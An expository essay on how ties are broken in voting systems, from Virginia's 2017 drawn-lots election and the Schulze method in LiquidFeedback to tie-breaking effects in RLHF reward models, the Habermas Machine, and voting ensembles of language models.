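In 2017, a recount for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates put the Democrat Shelly Simonds one vote ahead of the Republican David Yancey. The next day, a court awarded Yancey a disputed ballot, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each. The voter had marked both candidates and then struck a line through the mark for Simonds.

Virginia law requires the State Board of Elections to settle such a tie by drawing lots in public. In January 2018 the board drew Yancey's name from a bowl. This gave Republicans a 51–49 majority in the chamber, which would otherwise have been evenly split.

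If support for each candidate could have been anywhere between 45% and 55%, a contest of this size would tie about once in 2,300 times. The draw gave both candidates the same chance and people could watch it, but it also decided control of the chamber.

### Schulze's method and its ties

Online platforms cannot easily draw lots in front of witnesses. The platform LiquidFeedback changed its tie-breaking rule in 2014 after discovering that the old one gave some proposals an unfair advantage. It counts votes by the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997 and sets out in detail in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). Debian, a software project, adopted the method in 2003 by 144 votes to 16. According to an October 2026 version of the paper, more than 200 organisations with over four million members now use it. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups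 whose members disagree, also uses it.

The method starts from head-to-head contests between options. Each victory is a link from the winner to the loser, and its strength is the number of voters on the winning side. Links can form a path, whose strength is that of its weakest link. One option ranks above another if the strongest path from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest path back.

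Among the nine voters, a beats b with 6 votes, b beats c with 7, and c beats a with 5. The link from a to b has strength 6, and the only path back, through c, has strength 5, so a ranks above b. The same comparison puts a above c and b above c. In effect, the method ignores the weakest link in the cycle.

Ties for first place are rare under Schulze's method when the electorate is large. Ties for lower places can be much more persistent, as an example with 63 voters shows.

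| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 12 | A, B, C, D |
| 6 | A, D, B, C |
| 9 | B, C, D, A |
| 15 | C, D, A, B |
| 21 | D, B, A, C |

The head-to-head results are as follows.

- A beats B by 33 to 30 and C by 39 to 24.
- B beats C by 48 to 15.
- C beats D by 36 to 27.
- D beats A by 45 to 18 and B by 42 to 21.

Here D ranks first and C last. The strongest path from A to B runs through C and D, with links of 39, 36 and 42. The strongest path from B to A also runs through C and D, with links of 48, 36 and 45. The weakest link in both paths is C's victory over D, so both have a strength of 36, and A and B tie for second place.

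All six victories have different strengths, and neither adding a voter who prefers A to B nor multiplying the electorate by a thousand would break the tie. Ties of this kind therefore do not disappear as more people vote, unlike those in the table for two options.

Schulze's tie-breaking procedure removes the link that the two paths share and compares the strongest remaining paths. Without the link from C to D, A still beats B directly with 33 votes. B can reach only C, which has no other victories, so B has no path to A. The final ranking is D, A, B, C.

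Settling ties one pair at a time can create a cycle, but Schulze proves that his procedure avoids this. If a ties with b and b ties with c, while c ranks above a, forbidding different links in the two ties could put a above b and b above c, which would complete a cycle. But in this case the two ties must share the same weakest link, so forbidding it affects both comparisons in the same way and the ranking stays consistent.

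### How LiquidFeedback came to favour early proposals

Organisations use LiquidFeedback to draft proposals online and vote on them. Members rank the proposals together with the status quo, which the software treats differently from the other options. Behrens (2014), one of the developers, uses an example to explain the difficulty with this in *How Chaos Protected the Status Quo (more than we intended to)*.

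| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49% | B, A, status quo |
| 21% | Status quo, B, A |
| 19% | Status quo, A, B |
| 11% | A, status quo, B |

B beats A by 70% to 30%, A beats the status quo by 60% to 40%, and the status quo beats B by 51% to 49%. Schulze's method disregards the narrowest victory and ranks B first, A second and the status quo last. But adopting B would impose a change that a majority opposes.

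Up to version 3.0.0, the default settings allowed only the top-ranked proposal to win. They also rejected any proposal that the status quo beat through a chain of majorities. In the example, the status quo beats B and B beats A, so this test excluded A and the status quo stayed in place. The developers wanted to prevent a series of votes from replacing one decision after another.

They then learned of results by McKelvey and Colin Bell, which imply that under certain assumptions such a chain almost always exists between any two options. A minority with enough support to put forward proposals could, in theory, protect the status quo by adding proposals that complete a chain.

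Version 3.0.1, released in April 2014, switched this test off by default and used the rule Schulze recommended instead. The winner is now the highest-ranked proposal that beats the status quo head to head and also ranks above it. In the example, A wins despite ranking second. If the members voted again, B would replace A, since 70% prefer B. Behrens considers this instability a smaller problem than letting a minority block change.

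As a side effect, the new rule made ties for second and third place matter, because a proposal could now win from those places. These ties were more persistent than ties for first place. LiquidFeedback broke ties by choosing the proposal created first, which had seemed reasonable while only first place mattered, because ties for first place were rare. Suppose A and B tie in the example with 63 voters, and D cannot win because it lacks the required majority against the status quo. If a member had created B a day before A, B would win, although more voters prefer A.

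Behrens (2014) calls breaking ties by creation time unfair in *Search for a Tie-breaker*, because it gave early proposals an advantage in more than rare cases. It could reward a group for submitting a rough draft before anyone else had finished a careful one, while an alphabetical list at least gives members no reason to hurry.

### Random ballots and what voters can check

Version 3.0.2 adopted Schulze's procedure of forbidding shared links. In the 63-voter example, A now beats B whichever proposal came first. Creation time still matters, but much less. When two links are equally strong, the procedure uses a tie-breaking ranking of the candidates to decide which link counts as weaker. Schulze builds that ranking by drawing ballots at random, while LiquidFeedback uses the order in which members created the proposals.

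The developers rejected random ballots because voters could not verify an electronic draw. People watching the Virginia board could see that nobody had looked into the bowl, but members of an online platform see only the ballot the server displays and cannot tell whether an administrator repeated the draw to get a result they liked. Creation times are public, so anyone can repeat the count and get the same winner.

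A physical draw would meet this objection, but the platform would have to hold one for every vote, because Schulze's algorithm requires the tie-breaking ranking before the count, whether or not it turns out to matter. Because creation order now matters only in unusual cases, the developers' choice seems sensible for routine decisions. It is harder to defend for an important one, where removing the earlier proposal's small but predictable advantage might be worth the trouble of a public draw.

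Behrens pointed out that the software still could not readily detect whether creation order had affected a result, because the tie-breaking ranking entered the calculation every time. He suggested that a later version might record this, and that it might be better to apply creation order directly to the proposals still tied at the end.

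## Where AI systems trained on human preferences break ties

LiquidFeedback's developers knew their software contained a tie-breaking rule and could argue about which rule to use. Companies that train language models on human preferences also have to break ties, but they often do it through steps that serve another purpose.

AI systems are usually trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a reward model on many such choices, which scores each response, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. They keep it close to the reference model, the language model as it was before this training. Ties can arise in the labels, in the scores, and in the final choice of a response.

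### When annotators split evenly

Suppose ten annotators compare responses a and b and split 5–5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard format in which each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so a record cannot mark a tie. Engineers can keep all ten labels, count the pair as half a win for each response, drop the pair, or toss a coin and record one winner.

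Keeping all ten labels has the same effect as counting half a win for each response, but the other choices can change the reward model a good deal. Suppose the annotators also prefer a to a third response c by 9 to 1, and b to c by 6 to 4. The table shows the predicted share of annotators who prefer a to b, according to a standard reward model fitted to these comparisons.

| Treatment of the 5–5 split | Predicted share preferring a to b |
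|---|---|
| Keep all ten labels, or count half a win each | 61% |
| Drop the pair | 86% |
| Toss a coin, a wins all ten labels | 95% |
| Toss a coin, b wins all ten labels | 25% |

Annotators split evenly between a and b, so the true share preferring a is 50%. Even the first treatment gives a different figure, because each response gets a single score and a did better than b against c. If engineers drop the pair, only the comparisons with c remain. The odds against c are 9 to 1 for a and 1.5 to 1 for b, which implies odds of 6 to 1 for a over b. Coin tosses favour neither side over many pairs, but they can badly distort the scores for any one prompt.

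If people are evenly split over which of two outputs is better and only one annotator labels the pair, the choice of annotator decides the label. This amounts to breaking the tie by random ballot, perhaps without anyone realizing it.

An even split can mean that annotators don't care which response wins, or that they divide into two equal camps with strong views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish these cases. The tie-break matters much more in the second case, because half the people lose something they care about. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell the cases apart. How long an annotator takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is.

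### Why rewards follow the Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), it predicts that a random annotator prefers a to b with probability

F(r(a) − r(b)), where F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

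If the number of comparisons is unlimited and each response can take any score, the scores rank responses by the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

1. Raising r(a) a little raises a's predicted win rate against every other response. At the best fit no such change can help, which requires a's average predicted win rate to equal its actual average win rate.
2. The actual average win rate is a's Borda score, up to a constant, because that score counts the votes a receives across all its head-to-head contests.
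3. The average of F(r(a) − r(z)) over all responses z increases with r(a). A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, and equal Borda scores mean equal rewards.

If the nine voters from the first section were annotators and each compared every pair, a and b would each get 10 votes and c would get 7. Because each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the best fit gives a and b the same reward and gives c a reward that is lower by ln(11/7), or about 0.45. The reward model then predicts an even split between a and b, although six of the nine annotators prefer a.

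The choice of responses to compare can break this tie. If engineers add a paraphrase of c that the annotators rank next to c, b leads a by 17 votes to 14. If they instead add a paraphrase of a, and the annotators have no preference between the two versions, a leads b by 14.5 to 13. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can express one answer in many ways. They describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. It calculates the weights by assigning random points to the nearest response, and it breaks ties between equally near responses at random.

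### Majority labels and missing features

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep only the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. This changes the implied rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts the contests a response wins. The nine annotators' rankings produce a three-way Copeland tie, so all three responses get the same reward. The 7–2 preference for b over c now counts the same as the 5–4 preference for c over a.

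Majority labels can also exaggerate a narrow lead. If a wins all its contests by 51 to 49, every label from those contests favours a. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 100% chance of winning only when the gap in scores is infinite, so training keeps widening a's lead until the engineers stop or some other constraint limits it.

No set of scores can represent a majority cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three responses where two-thirds majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. To predict these majorities, each response would have to score ln 2 more than the one it beats. The three gaps would then add up to 3 ln 2, but the differences between fixed scores around a cycle always add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three responses the same score.

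Ties can also come from the features a reward model uses. In the same example, the first and third responses share one feature and differ in another. A model that uses only the shared feature has to score them equally, although two thirds of the annotators prefer the third response to the first. Adding the other feature allows different scores, but no scores can fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the error from merging responses that people distinguish and the error from preferences that no scores can fit. In their tests, which included three sets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

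### The reference model as a tie-breaking rule

Once the reward model is ready, engineers train the language model to increase its average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this training as a formula:

trained probability ∝ reference probability × exp(β × reward).

Here a larger β means a weaker penalty (some authors use β for the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning). Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b gives

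trained(a)/trained(b) = reference(a)/reference(b) × exp(β(r(a) − r(b))).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the two responses keep the odds they had under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model produces a with probability 0.05, b with probability 0.30 and c with probability 0.65. With the nine annotators' rewards and β = 10, the trained model produces a 14% of the time, b 84% and c 2%. Training has nearly eliminated c, but b is still six times as likely as a, although two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b. If the engineers had used majority labels, all three rewards would have been equal and training would have left the probabilities unchanged, including the 65% for c, the response with the lowest Borda score.

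The formula from Halpern and colleagues implies that the reference model acts as a tie-breaking rule, though they do not describe it as one. It works much like a rule that favours the status quo, because responses with equal rewards keep whatever advantage they already had. It also violates neutrality. If every annotator swapped a and b, the rewards would still tie and b would still be six times as likely. This has some merit, since the reference model may favour b because b is more fluent. But it may also favour b just because similar wording was common in its training text, which the annotators did not influence.

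Most tie-breaking rules pick one winner, whereas the trained model usually draws a new response each time someone enters the prompt. Users therefore get response a in some conversations and response b in others. If the operator sets the system to return only the most probable response, users always get b.

The reference model also influences close decisions that are not ties. Suppose a's reward is 0.1 higher than b's, so that a predicted 52.5% of annotators prefer a. The outcome then depends on β.

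| β | exp(β × 0.1) | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 5.4 to 1 for b |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.2 to 1 for b |
| 50 | 148 | 25 to 1 for a |

For a to overcome b's initial advantage of 6 to 1, β times the reward gap must exceed ln 6, or about 1.79. The gap must therefore exceed about 0.18 at β = 10, but only about 0.036 at β = 50, where a reward model error of about that size could reverse the order. Halpern and colleagues warn that a large β can magnify errors that looked minor when engineers fitted the rewards. Close decisions depend on the reference model when β is small, and on small reward differences that may be noise when β is large. Real training only approximates the formula, which adds further error.

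Close decisions are hard to implement even without a reference model. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a system that repeatedly chooses between two options and aims to maximise people's weighted average utility. The best behaviour is unique if one option has a higher average than the other in every choice. Where the averages are equal, both options are equally good. As the margin between them approaches zero, the system needs ever larger parameters to choose the better option reliably. If the smallest nonzero margin is 0.1, their bound guarantees a welfare loss below 1% once the parameters' scale reaches about 53. For a margin of 0.01, the same guarantee requires a scale of about 530.

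### Mixing responses in a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two versions of the language model instead of reducing preferences to scores. Each version responds to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers its response. The goal is to find a version that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, usually by having the model play against itself.

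For a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. For the nine annotators, this lottery produces a with probability 5/9, b with probability 1/9 and c with probability 3/9. With the same annotators and the reference model above, RLHF with β = 10 produced b with probability 84%. Slightly under half of the difference between 1/9 and 84% arises because the reference model produces b more often than a. If it had produced a and b equally often, and c as often as before, RLHF would still have produced b with probability about 49%, because the rewards of a and b tie.

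When annotators' majority preferences form a cycle, Nash learning sets how often each response in the cycle appears and draws one at random each time, without identifying a best one. Someone who asks the question once sees one response and has no way of knowing that the majorities formed a cycle.

Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model here too, which gives the game exactly one solution even where there would otherwise be many maximal lotteries. Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and annotators split evenly between them. Neither version can gain by changing its mixture, so each minimises its penalty by copying the reference model. If the reference model favours b by 6 to 1, so does the trained model. The reference model again breaks the tie, although this method has no reward scores.

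Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues compare the two by distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case consistent with the annotators' choices. Let η measure how sharply those choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the distortion of RLHF without a penalty can be about η or more, while that of Nash learning is at most about η/2. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee lower distortion. These guarantees concern average utility, so a particular user may still draw a bad response.

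### Whether Arrow's theorem limits alignment

In 2023, Abhilash Mishra argued that impossibility theorems from social choice rule out a single, universal way of aligning AI systems through democratic feedback. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues were more constructive, arguing in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. Recent surveys have mostly followed the second approach. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that classical results usually concern the worst case and ignore which preferences actually occur. Such results can therefore rule out methods that would work well on realistic data.

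How far Arrow's theorem applies depends on the part of the system. The table compares an unconstrained Bradley–Terry reward with the majority preferences that underlie Nash learning, for the case where annotators compare every pair of responses.

| Arrow's condition | Bradley–Terry reward | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every profile | Yes, if scores can grow without limit | Yes |
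| Ranks all options transitively | Yes | No, they can form a cycle |
| Pareto condition | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes |
| No dictator | Yes | Yes |

A reward model ranks responses by a numerical score, so its ranking is always transitive. Arrow's theorem implies that it must violate another condition, and like the Borda count, it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash learning relaxes transitivity instead. The theorem constrains both methods, but it does not show that alignment is impossible.

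Real training data cover only a small sample of comparisons, so the reward model has to use features to estimate people's preferences about everything else. It can then violate even the Pareto condition, a problem that Arrow's theorem does not predict. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and others that a reward based on a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response that every annotator prefers below the alternative. The same weights have to serve all comparisons, so fitting other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous preference if they are more numerous or involve larger differences in features.

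Some claims about Arrow's theorem are actually about Condorcet's much older paradox. Dong and colleagues cite Arrow, among others, for the point that no single score can fit annotators' combined preferences when these contain a cycle, but their own example shows that the cycle alone is enough to prove this. They also cite a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. A result like that needs further assumptions, such as a growing number of responses, because with three responses and random rankings the probability of a cycle levels off at about 8.8%.

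A model that draws its responses at random does not need to rank them, so it could treat two tied responses equally by producing each half the time. The reference model's odds prevent this, but using those odds is a design choice that Arrow's theorem does not require.

### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems hold explicit elections instead of building a voting rule into their training. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that members of a small group might all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

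Each member of a group writes down an opinion in private. A language model drafts candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by Schulze's method. Each of these simulated elections has 16 candidates, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). The members then rank the winners of four such elections themselves, and Schulze's method picks the final statement. The members can criticise it, and the system drafts revised versions for another vote.

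Ties are a real possibility because the groups typically have only five members. If all five submit strict rankings, every contest between two statements ends 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) notes that Schulze's method has a unique winner when all the margins differ. Four statements produce six contests, but only three margins are possible, so this guarantee never applies.

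With five members, any cycle among three leading statements produces a tie for first place. Each member's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the winning sides get at most ten votes in total. Each majority needs at least three votes, so at least two of them must be 3–2. Schulze's method normally ranks a cycle by disregarding its narrowest majority, but here at least two are equally narrow. If five people ranked three statements at random, such a tie would happen about 7% of the time. Ties would be less common in groups whose members agree more than they would by chance.

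The ties in the final election come from the voting method. With five members and four statements, a tie-breaking rule that treats members and statements equally could always pick one statement, because no prime number up to 4 divides 5. With 16 candidates, any such rule that also meets the Pareto condition must sometimes leave a tie, because the prime 5 is below 16 and divides the number of members.

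It is unclear how the machine settles such ties. The 2024 article's description of the method requires that near-identical statements not split the vote, and refers readers to a supplement for details. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by the developers Tessler, Evans and colleagues, names Schulze's method in its technical account. Neither description mentions ties.

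Implementations of the Schulze method break ties differently. Schulze draws ballots at random, whereas SVVAMP, a software library for studying the manipulation of elections, elects the tied candidate with the lowest number. If a system numbered statements in the order a language model drafted them, SVVAMP's rule would favour early drafts, much as LiquidFeedback once favoured early proposals. Nobody would notice this in the simulated elections, because members never see the losing statements.

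Chooi and colleagues make the more basic objection that Schulze's method lets a slight majority override a minority. Suppose a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Chooi and colleagues would instead let any group of members block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. A group with 30% of the members, for example, could block a statement if they all preferred the same 70% of the alternatives. Several statements may survive these vetoes, so a system that displays only one would still need a way to choose.

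### Agents that vote for absent users

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and can join discussions while the user is away. Agents write candidate statements and rank them, and Schulze's method picks the winner. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when they wrote.

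When an agent's memory of its user doesn't determine an opinion, the language model may supply one. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues think the model's tendencies may be replacing information about the user, though their comparison does not establish the cause. If they are right, a language model is again determining answers that people's stated preferences leave open.

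Because agents can add statements at any time and Schulze's method needs complete rankings, the site places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders it. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can create ties. Suppose one agent ranks statement a above b and another ranks b above a. When someone adds statement n, the rankings become a, n, b and b, n, a. Every pairwise comparison is now 1–1, so all three statements tie. Swapping a and b gives the same two rankings, so a tie-breaking rule that treats all agents equally and all statements equally can elect only n, which neither agent has evaluated yet.

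## What experiments with groups of language models have measured

Habermolt's agents vote on behalf of their users. Developers also have language models vote to get more accurate answers, and these votes don't represent anyone's preferences. Researchers can easily repeat these votes and often know the right answer, so they can measure how often ties occur and how different tie-breaking rules affect the results.

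The votes can come from one model or several. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one technique, self-consistency, is to ask it repeatedly and return the most common answer. An ensemble combines answers to the same question from different models, or from differently trained versions of one model. In both cases the "voters" are outputs of a program, so giving one model two votes isn't unfair to anyone, and equal treatment matters only if it helps the group find the right answer.

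### Forecasts by committee

Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, had 25 language models predict events that took place after the models' training data ended. They clustered the models by how similar their written reasoning was on 350 unrelated questions. They then formed a committee by taking the medoid, the model most similar to the rest of its cluster, from each of three clusters. On 100 questions from the FutureX-Past benchmark, the committee scored 0.302, against 0.296 for a vote among all 25 models.

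The questions come in four levels, and ties become more common as the answers become more complex.

| Level | Form of the answer | Weight in the score | Decisions that tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no | 10% | 22.3% |
| 2 | A set of items | 20% | 55.9% |
| 3 | An ordered list | 30% | 76.6% |
| 4 | An ordered list | 40% | 80.6% |

At level 1, the answer with the most votes wins. Sets and lists can be partly right, so at the other levels each answer's score is its average similarity to the other models' answers, and the highest score wins. For sets, similarity is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

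Suppose one model predicts {x, y} and another predicts {y, z}. They share one item, so their similarity is (2 × 1)/4 = 0.5. Both answers score 0.5 and tie, as any two different answers would, because each is compared only with the other. A third answer can break the tie. If another model predicts {y}, that answer has a similarity of 2/3 to each of the others and wins with an average of 0.67, against 0.58 for each of them. But if no two of the three answers share an item, they all score zero and tie again.

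The tie rates come from committees that vote in two stages. Up to four models vote within each of three clusters, and a second vote then chooses among the clusters' answers. A cluster with two voting models ties whenever they disagree.

Chetlapalli and colleagues chose three clusters, although a standard measure of cluster quality favoured two, to make the results depend less on the tie-breaking rule. With two medoids as voters, 72 of the 100 questions depended on the rule, and the choice of rule could change the score by 0.209. With three, 28 or 32 questions tied, depending on the clustering method, and the score varied by 0.012 or 0.052.

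On a second benchmark, Bench to the Future, the models gave probabilities for yes-or-no events. The committee's forecast was the median, and a median of at least 50% counted as "yes". This threshold is a small tie-breaking rule, since it turns a forecast of exactly 50% into a "yes". Chetlapalli and colleagues, however, consider ties impossible here because the median is a single number.

### Alphabetical order against 300 arbitrary rules

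For the main results on FutureX-Past, the researchers broke ties by taking the alphabetically first answer. To see how much this mattered, they rescored six two-stage committees under many pairs of rules, one for ties within clusters and one for ties between them. They compared each pair with a random choice among the tied answers. The expected score of a random choice is the average score of the tied answers, so a rule can beat it only by picking answers that score above that average.

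Alphabetical order scored below random choice on all six committees, by 0.0222 on average. If the committees were independent and the rule made no difference, the chance of it losing on all six would be 1 in 64. But the committees answered the same questions and shared many members, so one lucky or unlucky choice could affect several of them.

Chetlapalli and colleagues therefore measured how much better or worse than random choice a meaningless rule could do by luck. They created 300 rules that ordered the answers by code numbers unrelated to whether the answers were right. The rules' effects had a mean of −0.0038 and a standard deviation of 0.0262. The largest gain was 0.0802, and one in ten rules beat random choice on all six committees.

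| Rule within clusters | Rule between clusters | Committees above random | Average change | Arbitrary rules that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on all tied answers, splitting the cluster's vote | Reverse alphabetical | 6 of 6 | +0.0192 | About 19% |
| Follow the cluster's medoid | Reverse alphabetical | 5 of 6 | +0.0146 | About 25% |
| Reverse alphabetical | Prefer the answer from larger clusters | 6 of 6 | +0.0121 | About 28% |
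| Reverse alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 4 of 6 | +0.0104 | About 30% |
| Alphabetical | Alphabetical | 0 of 6 | −0.0222 | About 76% |

Alphabetical order is only 0.7 standard deviations below the average arbitrary rule, and about a quarter of the arbitrary rules did worse. None of the tested rules clearly did better than the arbitrary ones. Even the best pair relied on reverse alphabetical order, which is no more connected with the truth than alphabetical order is.

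Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that better tie-breaking is not a productive way to improve such forecasts, and they recommend random choice. The recommendation is sensible, but 100 questions are too few to support so strong a conclusion. One in twenty arbitrary rules gained about 0.04 or more, so a real improvement of 0.02 would have been indistinguishable from luck. They list no rule that uses the models' past accuracy, which seems the obvious thing to try.

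The gap between the three-model committee and the vote among all 25 is 0.006. The standard deviation of 0.0262 is more than four times as large, but it describes averages over six two-stage committees, while the three medoids vote in a single stage. The range of 0.052 for the three medoids themselves is a closer comparison, and it is almost nine times the gap.

Chetlapalli and colleagues argue that breaking ties alphabetically, if anything, hurt their method. But they measured this on the two-stage committees, so the rule may still have helped the three medoids or hurt the 25 models. On Bench to the Future, the three-model committee got 81 questions right and the full group got 80. Three well-chosen models may well match 25 at about a fifth of the cost, but these results can't show that they do better.

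### Fifty answers from one model

Ties were much rarer in the data reanalysed in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In each run, a model from the GPT-4.1 family answered the same question 50 times. Ties occurred in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split evenly about 11% of the time.

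AIME probably produces more ties because its questions are open-ended. A typical run contained roughly 9 to 20 different answers, so each leading answer got fewer votes, and small totals are more likely to be equal.

Zhang and colleagues broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered answer, which can favour small numbers on AIME. Choosing randomly among the tied answers instead changed their main measure by at most 0.009.

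Unlike accuracy, that measure covers only runs in which the most common answer is wrong. It is the share of the agreement in those runs that a simple simulation can reproduce. The simulation draws each answer independently, using the model's usual preferences on that question. In the GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced between 59% and 93% of the agreement.

Tie-breaking hardly affects this measure because tied answers have the same level of agreement. If two answers tie with 12 votes each, the winner has 24% of the votes whichever it is. The choice matters only if one of the tied answers is correct, because it then determines whether the run counts as wrong. The tie rates also limit the effect on accuracy, since a different rule could change the final answer in at most 7.5% of AIME runs and 0.8% of GPQA runs.

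| | Forecasting committees | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Up to four per cluster, then up to three between clusters | 50 |
| Answers | Yes or no, sets, ordered lists | One number or one letter |
| Ties | 22.3% to 80.6% of decisions | 0.8% to 7.5% of runs |
| Measured effect of tie-breaking | On the score for correct predictions | On a measure of agreement among wrong answers |

The results are compatible, because ties are common with a few votes on complicated answers and rare with fifty votes on simple ones. The figures 0.0262 and 0.009 measure different things, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more tie-breaking matters in one setting than in the other.

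### Asking for more votes, or for no answer

*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if votes are independent, the chance of a tie approaches zero as the group grows. The proof assumes that a question has one correct answer, one tempting wrong answer, and other wrong answers whose votes are too scattered for any of them to win.

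Suppose each vote has a 56% chance of being correct, a 24% chance of going to the tempting wrong answer and a 20% chance of going elsewhere. Their formula then gives a 7% chance of a tie with ten votes and 0.2% with fifty. If the correct and tempting answers each have a 40% chance, a tie has a 14% chance with ten votes and 6% with fifty. In large groups, ties therefore occur mostly on questions where a wrong answer is about as likely as the right one. On those questions, more votes from the same model don't reliably identify the right answer.

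The researchers suggest three ways to handle a tie: return no answer, ask for more votes until the tie breaks, or choose one of the leading answers at random. They consider random choice only slightly worse than asking for more votes, which can be expensive.

Returning no answer can be useful even without a tie. In one test by Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues, models read 500 heart-surgery reports and extracted details such as the severity of a leaking mitral valve. As the researchers required more agreement before accepting an answer about the leak's severity, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 70% to 93%, but more reports were left without an answer. If an answer needs more than half the votes, at most one can qualify, but someone still has to deal with the questions the group leaves unanswered.

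### Asking for rankings

A model can also rank several answers in each response instead of naming one, which gives more information for separating the leading answers. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) tested this with eight responses per question. It measured ties with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and open-ended factual questions (WikiData).

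| Voting rule | Ties on CommonsenseQA | Ties on WikiData |
|---|---|---|
| Most common single answer | 5.08% | 4.33% |
| Instant runoff | 3.77% | 4.33% |
| Borda count | 4.42% | 4.00% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 2.29% | 3.67% |

Mean reciprocal rank gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then takes the average. The unequal gaps between these scores probably explain why it tied least often. A first and a third place are worth the same as two second places under Borda, but under mean reciprocal rank they total 4/3 rather than 1.

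The reduction in ties was clear on CommonsenseQA but tiny on WikiData, where the best rule produced 11 ties instead of 13 in a sample of 300 questions. Wang and colleagues say that Borda and mean reciprocal rank tie less often than instant runoff, but Borda tied more often than instant runoff on CommonsenseQA.

They broke the remaining ties by choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability according to the model. Each additional token (a word or part of one) can only lower this total, so the rule tends to favour short answers. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they had the model choose among the tied answers.

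Mean reciprocal rank also raised Llama's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on each of the two datasets. This gain may not come from having fewer ties, because rankings can change the winner even when the first choices don't tie.

### A logic solver for close votes

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system in which five classifiers vote on whether an argument is valid, and a logic solver takes over whenever the vote is 3–2. Akinfaderin and Diallo call the solver a tiebreaker, although five classifiers cannot tie on a yes-or-no question. They tested the system on 960 syllogisms, some with absurd content, because language models tend to confuse a believable conclusion with a valid argument.

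The vote was 3–2 on 76 syllogisms. The solver agreed with the majority on 46 of these and reversed it on 30, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. Average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. If each reversal had been as likely to hurt as to help, 19 or more of the 30 would have been correct about 10% of the time, so this is at best weak evidence of a benefit.

All 11 errors were rejections of valid syllogisms. A language model first has to translate each argument into formal logic, and a mistranslation can easily make a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid. In one case, the translation missed the double negative in "There are no humans that are not made of glass".

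Unlike alphabetical order, the solver provides evidence about which answer is right, but this evidence helps only when the vote is weak. Accuracy fell to 91.7% when the solver also decided 4–1 votes, and to 74.7% when it was used alone.

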